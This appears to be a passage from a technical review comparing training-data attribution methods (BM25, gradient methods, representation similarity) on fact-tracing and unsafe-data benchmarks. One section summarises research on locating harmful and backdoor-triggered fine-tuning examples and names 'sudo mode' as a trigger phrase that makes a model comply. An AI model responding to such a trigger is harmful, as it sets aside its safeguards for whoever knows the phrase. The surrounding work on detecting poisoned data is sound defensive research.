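An MRR of 100 means TracIn ranked a correct document first for every query. BM25's MRR was higher than it was on real facts, but nearly half of its top ten documents were wrong. The design of the dataset probably explains both results. If the four names are equally common, about one in sixteen correct documents uses the same names as the query for both entities, so BM25 can easily find several correct documents, but not enough to fill its top ten.

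This result shows that varied names hurt word matching, and that gradients can identify the right documents when the facts are new and cleanly separated. However, it is weaker evidence for TracIn than the first benchmark is for BM25. TracIn's score is an upper bound because the method ranked only the candidates. A search of all 3.19 million examples might have found wrong documents with higher scores.

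The test may also have been harder for BM25 than it needed to be. The software split text only at spaces, so it would treat "entity-4" and "4-entity" as unrelated words. Also splitting at hyphens would have let BM25 match these two names through the number 4, but not match "4" with "IV". Real names vary in both ways. For example, BM25 can easily match "Marie Curie" with "Curie, Marie", but not with "Maria Skłodowska".

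Akyürek and colleagues say that they included BM25 mainly as a reference point, and that its lead doesn't make it the best possible method for fact tracing. An MRR of 77.55 still leaves many queries without a correct sentence ranked first. They also tested only one model and ranked only fine-tuning examples, not pretraining data.

### Later tests

Later studies have also found that BM25 outperforms gradient-based methods on real facts, using other models and larger sets of candidates. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, reports an MRR of 77 for BM25, 42 for TRAK and 9 for TracIn with a smaller version of mT5. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *FASTTRACK*, used a fixed pool of 10,000 examples and measured F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. BM25 scored 0.40 and TracIn 0.02, although BM25 did much worse when they paraphrased the queries. Chang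 and colleagues found that BM25 also outperformed TrackStar with an 8-billion-parameter model. The near tie on recall is less well supported. When Yu and colleagues searched the full FTRACE-TREx training set for 50 facts, BM25 selected 76% of the correct examples and three gradient-based methods selected between 8% and 28%, though they didn't test the combination that had roughly matched BM25. The reversal on invented facts seems to depend on how much the names vary. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts with unique names or distinctive attribute words, BM25 found nearly all the correct documents, while most standard gradient-based methods missed the majority.

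## Why does word matching rival gradient-based methods on fact tracing?

BM25 doesn't use the model, yet on real facts it usually does better than methods that compare the model's gradients. The benchmarks may suit it, because a question about Marie Curie and a sentence that answers it will both contain her name. Gradient-based methods may also lose information that is in the text. A gradient shrinks once the model has learned a fact well, and a document's score combines the few words that state the fact with hundreds that don't. Some gradient scores are also partly a form of word matching, which would make it harder for them to beat BM25.

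### A test without shared names

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test in which the query and the correct documents share almost no distinctive words. They started with short factual prompts whose answers were one of 20 entities, such as "Italy" or "Microsoft", and set aside 10% of the prompts for testing. In half of the rest, they replaced the correct answer with a particular wrong one. They then added 3,000 unrelated facts, which brought the training set to 5,473 examples.

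In one example from Jiao and colleagues, "Canada" replaces "Italy", so a training example states that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. After training, the model answers that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The task is to find the altered examples behind such an answer. The only distinctive word these examples might share with the query is "Canada", which also appears in true statements about Canada. Jiao and colleagues used only test prompts that produced the expected wrong answer in all five runs.

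The table shows Recall@50, with MRR in brackets. Grad-Dot takes the dot product of two gradients. Grad-Sim takes their cosine similarity, which ignores their size. LESS also compares directions, but compresses the gradients first.

| Model | BM25 | Grad-Dot | Grad-Sim | LESS | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.305 (0.771) | 0.466 (0.768) | 0.493 (0.836) | 0.500 (0.772) | 0.465 (0.766) |
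| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.236 (0.683) | 0.465 (0.786) | 0.584 (0.839) | 0.573 (0.807) | 0.485 (0.881) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.313 (0.826) | 0.226 (0.303) | 0.626 (0.970) | 0.491 (0.991) | Not run |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, Grad-Sim found twice as many of the altered examples as BM25. When the same team tested that model on real facts from FTRACE, BM25 had a Recall@50 of 0.87 and Grad-Sim had 0.26. BM25's lead therefore depends heavily on shared wording.

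Jiao and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods consistently do better than BM25 on this task, but their table has exceptions. With the largest model, Grad-Dot did worse than BM25 on both measures. With Pythia, BM25's MRR was slightly higher than Grad-Dot's and EK-FAC's. Some of these differences may also be noise. The test set must have had about 275 prompts, and Pythia gave the altered answer to only 9% of them, which leaves at most about 25 queries.

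The test also counts documents as correct if they influenced the answer, even if they don't support it. For example, a statement that a cheese comes from Canada taught the model to write "Canada" where "Italy" belongs, but it doesn't support the claim that Ferrero died in Canada. A retraining experiment confirms that Grad-Sim found examples with this effect. After the team removed Grad-Sim's ten top-ranked examples for each entity and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model, the model gave the altered answer to 1% of the queries, compared with 27% when they removed BM25's top ten and 33% when they removed Grad-Dot's. However, someone looking for documents that state a claim can usually search for the names in it, which this test prevents.

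### Saturation

Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. The usual training loss, called *cross-entropy*, is −log p. An alternative is the *negative log-odds*, −log(p / (1 − p)), which compares the probability of the correct token with that of all the others combined. By the chain rule, their gradients are

∇(−log p) = −(1 / p) ∇p

∇(−log(p / (1 − p))) = −(1 / (p(1 − p))) ∇p

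The first is the second multiplied by 1 − p:

cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Yu and colleagues also work out how large each gradient can be with respect to the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. With a large vocabulary, the limits are approximately:

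| Probability of the correct token | Size of cross-entropy gradient | Size of log-odds gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.71 | 1 to 1.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.014 | 1 to 1.41 |

Suppose a training document states that Curie was born in Warsaw and later calls Warsaw "sprawling". If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99 and "sprawling" a probability of 0.01, cross-entropy multiplies the log-odds gradient by 0.01 for "Warsaw" and by 0.99 for "sprawling", so the adjective gets 99 times as much weight as the word that states the fact.

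A factor of 1 − p also scales the query's gradient, but this doesn't affect a ranking by dot product. The query has only one answer token here, so the factor multiplies every document's score equally. The documents' gradients do harm the ranking, because each token in them has its own factor.

A small gradient correctly indicates that another training step on the document would barely change the model's prediction. But we usually want to know which documents taught the model the fact, and it learned from them earlier, when p was lower. TracIn adds up scores from several checkpoints to address this, but that helps only if some of the checkpoints come from before the model learned the fact.

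### Dilution

A gradient-based method normally scores a document by averaging over all its tokens, which can hide a few highly relevant ones. Suppose two tokens in a 240-token document each score 10 for the Curie query and the others score zero. The document's average is 0.083, so it would rank below a document that has no relevant tokens but whose tokens all happen to score 0.1.

Yu and colleagues call this effect *dilution* and fix it by averaging only the highest-scoring tokens. With the top ten, the first document scores 2 and the second still scores 0.1. Irrelevant words affect BM25 much less, because a word that isn't in the query adds nothing to the score and changes the result only by making the document longer.

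Saturation makes dilution worse. If the model has learned the fact, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks for the tokens that state it, but shrinks much less for tokens the model still predicts poorly.

### Word matching inside gradients

A model's embedding layer is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. If a token doesn't occur in a text, changing its row can't affect how the model reads that text, so the row's gradient is zero. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, use this to simplify TracIn. When they compare only the embedding-layer gradients of a document d and a query q, the score at each checkpoint becomes

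score(d, q) = Σ g_w(d) · g_w(q)

The sum covers only the words w that occur in both texts, and g_w is the gradient for w's row. BM25 also adds up one number for each shared word, but it gets that number from word counts, while the embedding-layer method gets it from the model.

The model can therefore take context into account. In one example, two sentence pairs had the same label and both used "not" as an ordinary negation, and the word contributed 0.34 to their score. When one pair instead used it in the phrase "not only", the word contributed −0.05. Two texts with no ordinary words in common can also get a high score, because the software adds the same start and end markers to every text, and their gradients carry information about the whole text.

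Yeh and colleagues tested how much of the embedding-layer method's success came from word overlap. They fine-tuned a small BERT model, which reads text rather than generating it, to detect toxic comments. For each test comment, they removed up to 100 top-ranked training comments, retrained the model, and measured the change in its score for the correct label. The score fell by an average of 0.100 with the embedding-layer method and by 0.013 with gradients from the last layer. With a third version, which measured similarity by TF-IDF word overlap, it fell by 0.067.

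Word overlap was therefore enough to do much better than last-layer gradients on this task. It did almost nothing on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The fall there was 0.004, compared with 0.198 for a version of the embedding-layer method that keeps each text's ten most important words. In that task, adding a single "not" can reverse the correct label even though the other words stay the same.

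This helps explain the first comparison between BM25 and TracIn, because Akyürek and colleagues got their best TracIn results from the embedding layer. In effect, they compared two ways of weighting shared words, and the weights based on word counts worked better on real facts.

Gradient-based methods shouldn't necessarily use the embedding layer, though. Yeh and colleagues argued that gradients from later layers largely cancel out across training examples, which makes their scores less informative. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) tested this on models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that the amount of cancellation didn't reliably predict which layers worked best, and that attention layers in the middle of the model gave better results than the embedding layer. Those tests looked for deliberately corrupted training examples in language-understanding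 tasks, so the results may not apply to fact tracing.

Word matching in the embedding layer also can't explain why gradient-based methods fail when they exclude that layer, as they did in the next experiment.

### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Existing benchmarks differ in training data, queries and tasks, so it is hard to tell why BM25's results vary between them. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to vary one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, so it could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents.

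Most of the tests use 50 invented functions. Each function's name is a new token, such as f7, and the function always returns the same new token, such as v7. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote documents of 109 to 170 words about each function, in styles that included tutorials, software tests and cheat sheets. The queries have the form "The output of f7(67) is". The team reserved the numbers from 1 to 100 for queries, so the documents never apply a function to any of them. The documents also never contain the phrase "the output of", so the model couldn't answer by repeating a memorised sentence.

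The team varied the number of documents about each function from 1 to 50. In some tests they also added a distractor for every document, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7". Each distractor has the same format and answer as the query but describes a different function.

A second task uses rules for sorting objects. One rule sends luggage to the "Birch" queue if it has a red strap and to the "Cedar" queue otherwise, whatever its other properties. The queries use a new noun, such as "valise" instead of "suitcase", and a combination of properties that the documents don't contain.

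If a fact has N documents, Recall@N is the share of them that a method ranks in its top N. The last three columns show results with 50 documents per fact:

| Method | Functions, 1 document each | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

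TRAK's recall fell sharply as the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50. Much of this drop was due to compression. TRAK normally reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and with 126,976 numbers instead, its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. The number of times each model saw a document also changed. Every model without distractors trained for about 1,000 steps, so it went through each document 200 times when there was one per function, but only four times when there were 50.

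The number of functions generally mattered less, although EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the team doubled the number from 50 to 100, with ten documents per function. TracIn averaged 0.21 on the basic function task despite using eight checkpoints, possibly because training loss fell so quickly that the model had learned most of the facts by the first checkpoint.

TRAK's failure with distractors is a clear case of saturation. TRAK multiplies a document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. The model had memorised the function documents, so this factor was below 0.01 for them. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors, probably because the model couldn't predict the random number in each one. So a distractor got roughly 20 to 30 times as much weight as a document that stated the fact, and TRAK ranked a distractor first for every query.

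BM25 did well because the function's name was enough to identify the relevant documents. Only documents about f7 contain the token "f7", and each sorting rule likewise has its own set of property words. A near-perfect score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that BM25 would work well with less distinctive wording. The failure of the gradient-based methods is more informative, because the documents clearly stated the facts and the model had learned most of them. Without distractors, the model answered every test question correctly once there were at least five documents per function.

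### Correcting the loss and the averaging

Yu and colleagues then made two changes to the gradient-based methods. They replaced each document's cross-entropy gradients with log-odds gradients and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens. With 50 documents per function and distractors, Grad-Dot's recall rose from 0.01 to 0.35 with the first change alone, to 0.30 with the second alone, and to 1.00 with both.

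The next table gives averages over different numbers of documents per fact:

| Task | Method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
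| Sorting rules | Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Without distractors, the log-odds gradients alone solved the function task, even when the team averaged over every token. So saturation was the main problem there, and dilution by itself did little harm.

With distractors, averaging over all tokens greatly reduced recall, largely because it favours short documents. The distractors have about 12 tokens and the function documents about 240, so dividing by length reduces a function document's score 20 times as much. Summing the log-odds scores without dividing by length raised Grad-Dot's recall from 0.05 to 0.85, so part of the apparent dilution in this test is a penalty on long documents.

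The sorting rules remained difficult for gradient-based methods. In one example, replacing cross-entropy gradients with log-odds gradients moved a correct document from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. The highest-scoring tokens had mostly been the names of objects, but with log-odds they were mostly "Cedar" and "Birch", the words that give the outcome. Even with both changes, the best gradient-based method averaged only 0.55, compared with 1.00 for BM25.

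These models are also more saturated than most because they were trained on each document between 4 and 200 times, while pretraining often uses a document only once or a few times. A pretrained model assigns very high probability to common facts and predictable phrases, but probably not to most of its training text. The log-odds correction may therefore help less with pretraining data.

### Removing the documents and retraining

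Yu and colleagues developed their two changes on their own benchmark, so they also tested the changes on real facts from FTRACE-TREX. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on FTRACE-TREX's 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that the model had learned from them. FTRACE-TREX labels 11,522 of the examples as stating one of these facts.

Each method ranked all the training examples for each fact. The team then removed 11,522 of them, cycling through the facts and taking the highest-ranked remaining example for each, and retrained the model from its pretrained state. They did this with eight random seeds, or three for BM25 and for the labelled examples. Models retrained on all the examples answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average, and the table shows how far accuracy fell from there.

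| Examples removed | Share of labelled examples among them | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, both changes | 28% | 46 |
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Grad-Dot, original | 8% | 7 |
| Grad-Dot, both changes | 18% | 23 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| All labelled examples | 100% | 9 |

The log-odds gradients improved all three gradient-based methods. Averaging only the top ten tokens made little further difference, perhaps because these examples are single sentences. (TRAK's compression mixes the tokens together, so the team couldn't apply this change to it.)

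BM25 found most of the examples that state the facts, but removing them had a fairly small effect. Accuracy fell by 3 points when the team removed BM25's top 2,000 examples, 5 points at 5,000 and 15 points at 11,522. Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest with both corrections lowered accuracy by 20, 32 and 46 points. Without the corrections, only EK-FAC had more effect than BM25 at all three sizes, lowering accuracy by 13, 25 and 30 points. Uncorrected TRAK had more effect than BM25 at the two smaller sizes (9 and 10 points) but less at the largest (8 points). Uncorrected Grad-Dot lowered accuracy by 3, 7 and 7 points, less than BM25 only at the largest size.

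Removing every labelled example reduced accuracy by only 9 points. Most of the examples that influenced the model's answers were therefore not labelled as correct in the benchmark.

Some of the examples that the corrected EK-FAC chose seem to have taught general patterns, such as what kind of answer a question about a birthplace needs, instead of particular facts. Removing the examples it chose also lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts with the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces, while removing BM25's examples lowered it by 2 points. Accuracy on facts with different relations barely changed in either case.

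### How much of the gap comes from the benchmarks?

The retraining test gives a rough estimate for real facts. The share of labelled examples that BM25 selected was 59 percentage points higher than the original EK-FAC's. The two changes reduced this gap to 48 points, closing about a fifth of it. The log-odds change closed about a sixth of TRAK's gap, and both changes together closed about a seventh of Grad-Dot's.

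Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the benchmark uses support as a proxy for influence. The corrected methods retrieved fewer of the labelled examples than BM25 did, but removing the examples they retrieved hurt the model's answers more. Gradient-based methods may also have other faults that nobody has corrected yet, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the labels.

On the invented functions, the gap came almost entirely from the gradient-based methods. Changing only how Grad-Dot computed its scores raised its average recall from 0.07 to 1.00, with the same documents, model and labels. The results on the sorting rules are harder to interpret. The gradient-based methods may still be missing something, but BM25 also has an advantage it wouldn't have on real documents, because no two rules share any property words.

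Yu and colleagues acknowledge that unique identifiers make their benchmark easy for BM25 and call for datasets in which shared wording isn't a reliable shortcut. Such a dataset would need documents that state the queried fact without using its distinctive names, and documents that use those names but state something else.

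## Does similarity of representations or embeddings work better?

BM25 misses documents that state a fact in different words, but embedding search might find them. Embedding search turns each text into a vector and ranks training documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths.

The vectors can come from the model whose output we want to trace or from a separate *text-embedding model*. Representation similarity (RepSim) uses the traced model's hidden states. Each layer computes one hidden state for every token, and RepSim compares some of these. Developers train text-embedding models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. These vectors don't depend on the traced model, so the documents would rank in the same order whichever model had produced the output.

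Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, compared searching with a model's own hidden states to searching with a separate embedding model. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on this task often answer yes merely because the two sentences share many words. For cases in which their model had made this mistake, they looked up the closest training examples. The two sentences in the top example had an average word overlap of 0.56 when the search used the model's hidden states and 0.38 when it used the separate embeddings, compared with 0.40 for random examples. Only the hidden states found examples with more overlap, on average, than random ones, and such examples could have taught the model the shortcut.

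Similarity doesn't establish influence, even when it is measured with the model's own representations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training data by similarity under a model's own encoder, but states that it does not claim to identify what caused an output.

Both kinds of search take less computation than gradients. RepSim runs each document through the model once, while a gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In a pretraining experiment by Jiao and colleagues, selecting data with RepSim and then training on it took 4.3 times as much computation as training alone, compared with 11 times for gradients. Hidden states, like gradients, need a new index for each model, but vectors from a separate embedding model can be reused for any number of models.

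### The link between hidden states and gradients

RepSim is closely related to a gradient-based score. The last layer of a language model multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W to get one score per token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Let e be the model's *error*: the list of predicted probabilities, minus 1 for the correct token. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the entry of W that links token i to dimension j of the hidden state is eᵢ × hⱼ. To get the dot product of two such gradients, we multiply matching entries and add up the results:

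g(q) · g(d) = Σ eᵢ(q) hⱼ(q) eᵢ(d) hⱼ(d) = [e(q) · e(d)] × [h(q) · h(d)]

The gradient score is therefore the similarity of the errors multiplied by the similarity of the hidden states. The same holds for cosine similarity, as *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) derives for a simple classifier. Yeh and colleagues similarly split influence functions over a whole network into a loss term for each text and a similarity term.

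An example with a vocabulary of two words shows when RepSim and the gradient score disagree. Suppose a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw" at a probability of 0.8 and "Paris" at 0.2. The error for "Warsaw" is then −0.2, and the error for "Paris" is 0.2. Suppose also that the model gives the correct last word of each training sentence a probability of 0.6, and that we compare hidden states of length 1, taken just before the last word:

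| Training sentence | Similarity of hidden states | Similarity of errors | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre Curie was born in Paris | 0.9 | −0.16 | −0.144 |
| The physicist Marie Curie came from Warsaw | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.112 |
| The pianist came from Warsaw | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.048 |

RepSim ranks the sentence about Pierre first, because it is nearly identical to the query up to the last word. The gradient score ranks it last, because a training step on it would make "Paris" more likely after similar text. The two methods agree on the order of the Warsaw sentences, which have the same correct answer and the same error.

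Ignoring the error can also help, because saturation doesn't directly lower RepSim scores. If the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99 in the second sentence, that sentence's gradient score would drop from 0.112 to 0.0028, well below the score of the sentence about the pianist, but its RepSim score would still be 0.7.

In real models with large vocabularies, two texts with different next words usually have an error similarity near zero, not a strongly negative one as in this example. RepSim can also use the hidden state *after* the answer, which should make it easier to tell the Warsaw and Paris sentences apart. The derivation covers only the last layer, and the gradients of other layers contain more information.

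Pezeshkpour and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of the error in a retraining experiment. They used BERT models for two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 50 test examples, they removed the 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. They computed gradients only for the last layer, so the dot product of gradients and the dot product of hidden states should differ almost entirely in the error factor.

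On the sentiment task, the probability fell by 0.516 with gradients and 0.513 with hidden states, so the error made almost no difference. On the other task, it fell by 0.446 with gradients and 0.273 with hidden states. But when the team removed only 50 examples on that task, it fell by 0.106 with hidden states and 0.022 with gradients, and the gradient result was no better than removing examples at random.

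### Layer, position and length

RepSim isn't a single method, because a model has many layers and a text has many tokens. Hanawa and colleagues tested the choice of layer on small classifiers of images, texts and tables. In one test, the closest training example had to belong to the class that the model predicted. In another, they merged the classes at random into two groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the closest example came from the same original class. For instance, a frog would be a wrong match for a cat even if both were in the same group. These are the average success rates:

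| Vectors compared by cosine similarity | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The last hidden layer did much better than the raw input on the first test but hardly better on the second. A plausible reason is that training pushes this layer to keep whatever separates the two groups, and a model can separate them while discarding much of the difference between cats and frogs. Using all the layers helped, but on some datasets the rankings barely depended on training, with a correlation above 0.7 between those from a trained network and those from a randomly initialised one. Gradients did almost perfectly on the first test largely because of the error factor, which is never negative for two examples of the same class.

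The best layer may be different for language models. On facts, Akyürek and colleagues got their best RepSim results from the embedding layer.

The choice of token also matters. In GPT-style models, a hidden state reflects only the text up to its own position, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole text. Jiao and colleagues use that token for RepSim, and also test RDS+, a variant that averages over all tokens with weights that depend on their position. The RDS baseline in *STRIDE* (2026) is an unweighted average. The last token's state may reflect how a text ends more than what it contains, while an average can dilute one relevant sentence in a long document. When Jiao and colleagues used RepSim and RDS+ to choose fine-tuning data, RDS+ did better on all three benchmarks, but only by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points on a single benchmark.

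A third choice is whether to account for vector length. The dot product does, so if the query vector has length 1, a document vector with length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 scores 1.0, while one with length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9. In the same-class test, replacing cosine similarity with the dot product lowered the success rate of the last hidden layer from 0.888 to 0.579. Gradients have the same problem. Hanawa and colleagues found that the dot product of gradients kept selecting the same few examples with unusually long gradients, whatever the query's class.

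A few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity, because hidden states in language models often have a handful of dimensions with far larger values than the rest. Suppose two vectors have 1,000 dimensions, the first is 100 in both, and the other 999 are randomly 1 or −1 in each. Their cosine similarity is about 10,000 / 10,999, or 0.91, although the vectors are unrelated in those 999 dimensions. Rescaling each dimension by how much it varies across documents reduces this effect.

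### Finding examples of the same kind

RepSim has done best when the task is to find training examples of a particular kind, such as harmful ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, compared it with three gradient-based methods, two that approximate the Hessian and one that leaves it out. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on several small datasets. In one test, the data contained 20 harmful examples and 230 ordinary ones, and the queries were other harmful requests. In another, the harmful examples contained one of five *backdoor triggers*, phrases such as "sudo mode" that make the model comply. The remaining tests used 1,000 examples each, sorted by emotion, grammatical task or type of arithmetic problem. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example was of the same kind as the query:

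| Test | Llama 2, RepSim | Llama 2, best gradient-based | Mistral, RepSim | Mistral, best gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 97.7% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 21.2% |
| Five triggers | 100% | 42.6% | 95.7% | 20.0% |
| Five emotions | 88.5% | 33.2% | 92.2% | 43.8% |
| Ten grammatical tasks | 100% | 39.0% | 100% | 54.1% |
| Ten types of arithmetic | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 96.0% |

RepSim's lead is very large, but these figures cover only the first result. In the harmful-data test, RepSim's top 20 contained 51% of the harmful examples for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral. Someone using the Mistral top 20 to clean the dataset would find about three of the 20 harmful examples.

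Li and colleagues also assume that the most influential examples are those of the same kind as the query. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, since fine-tuning on them raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from under 1% to about 91%. But the test doesn't check whether the top-ranked example had more effect than the other 19. Differences in style may also have helped RepSim, because the harmful and ordinary examples came from different datasets. When the query was a request for step-by-step instructions on insider trading, RepSim's top result was a request for step-by-step instructions on identity theft.

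One of the team's several explanations for the poor results of the gradient-based methods is that changes in a model's parameters don't correspond to changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on ordinary data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, though only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This is weak evidence against gradients, because they depend on the direction of a change as well as its size, and changes of equal size in different directions can easily have different effects.

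Jiao and colleagues set a harder version of the task in DATE-LM. They hid between 66 and 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and ranked the training examples by their average similarity to a few other unsafe examples. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. In a second version, they added 66 to 121 safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests:

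| Model | RepSim | LESS | Grad-Sim | RepSim, with refusals | LESS, with refusals | Grad-Sim, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.672 | 0.704 | 0.584 | 0.498 | 0.515 | 0.466 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.759 | 0.695 | 0.686 | 0.597 | 0.481 | 0.510 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.627 | 0.567 | 0.585 | 0.372 | 0.442 |

With the largest model, RepSim was almost perfect until the team added the refusals. A refusal and a harmful answer can follow the same request, so their hidden states are similar even though they train the model towards opposite behaviour, much like the Paris sentence in the earlier example. Scores for gradients also fell sharply, although gradients should in principle separate the two. The score for Wildguard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, barely changed, from 0.827 without the refusals to 0.817 with them.

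Good detection didn't lead to the safest models either. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest in the version without refusals, then retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often it fully complied with unsafe requests from the three sources of unsafe data:

| Examples removed | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
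| RepSim's top 30 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| All unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

LESS was much worse at detecting unsafe examples, but removing the examples it selected produced a safer model on all three sets. LESS may have found the most influential of the unsafe examples. However, the results look noisy, because on two sets, removing 30 examples with LESS appeared to work better than training without any unsafe examples.

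One way to deal with opposite examples is to compare differences between hidden states. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) does this for preference training, in which each training item pairs a better response with a worse one. It subtracts the worse response's hidden state from the better one's to get the direction in which the pair pushes the model. It then looks for pairs whose direction matches the change in behaviour between the original and trained models. A pair that favours refusal would point the opposite way from one that favours compliance. The paper reports that modifying the top-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the unwanted behaviour.

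### Tracing a single fact

RepSim is much less reliable for single facts. On real facts from FTRACE, Jiao and colleagues measured a Recall@50 of 0.37 for RepSim with the 8-billion-parameter model. That is higher than Grad-Sim's score but less than half of BM25's.

A simple model of a hidden state shows why this could happen. Suppose 60% of its squared length reflects the form of a sentence, 35% its general topic and 5% the particular person, and that these parts are at right angles. "Pierre Curie was born in Paris" has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" because they share the same form and topic. "Warsaw was the birthplace of Marie Curie" has a similarity of only 0.40 with that sentence because it shares the topic and person but not the form. The percentages are invented, but any vector whose length mostly reflects form and topic will have this problem. BM25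 avoids it by giving most of its weight to rare names.

The same property helps in a search for harmful requests or arithmetic problems, because those examples share form and topic. Such a search also has many correct answers, and the tests by Li and colleagues mostly reward finding just one. A search for a fact may have only a few correct documents among thousands that differ from them by a single name.

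RepSim did well on one factual task, the altered facts from DATE-LM. Its Recall@50 with the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.625, almost the same as Grad-Sim's. But this task is closer to finding a class than to tracing a fact, because the correct documents for a query were all the training examples with the same false answer, about 60 for the average entity.

The two methods again differed after retraining. Without RepSim's top ten examples for each entity, the model still gave the altered answer to 20% of the queries, compared with 1% without Grad-Sim's. If this result holds up, two methods can find the same number of correct documents but differ greatly in how influential those documents are. The experiment needs repeating, though, because removing ten examples leaves about five-sixths of the altered ones in place, so it is surprising that the false answers almost disappeared. With Pythia,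 the two methods gave nearly the same result (13%).

### Encoders trained for attribution

Ordinary embedding models learn from pairs of texts with similar meanings. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, instead trained one to predict the effects of training data. Their method, AirRep, starts from GTE-Small, an embedding model with 30 million parameters, and works as follows:

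1. Draw 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each from a collection of instructions or conversations.
2. Fine-tune a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on each subset.
3. Measure each copy's loss on test examples that it hasn't seen.
4. Adjust the embedding model so that, for any two subsets, the one that led to the lower loss on a test example gets the higher score. Ignore pairs whose losses are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise.

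AirRep scores a whole subset by taking a weighted average over the subset's examples. Each example's weight grows exponentially with the size of its own score, so the few examples closest to the query count most.

Sun and colleagues evaluated the method with the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). They fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 100 new subsets and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses for each test example. The table multiplies the averages by 100. LoGra is a gradient-based method that compresses gradients and approximates the Hessian:

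| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 11.94 | 3.86 |
| GTE-Small | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |
| TF-IDF word overlap | 2.52 | 7.24 | 5.24 | 24.94 | 9.98 |
| LoGra | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| AirRep | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |

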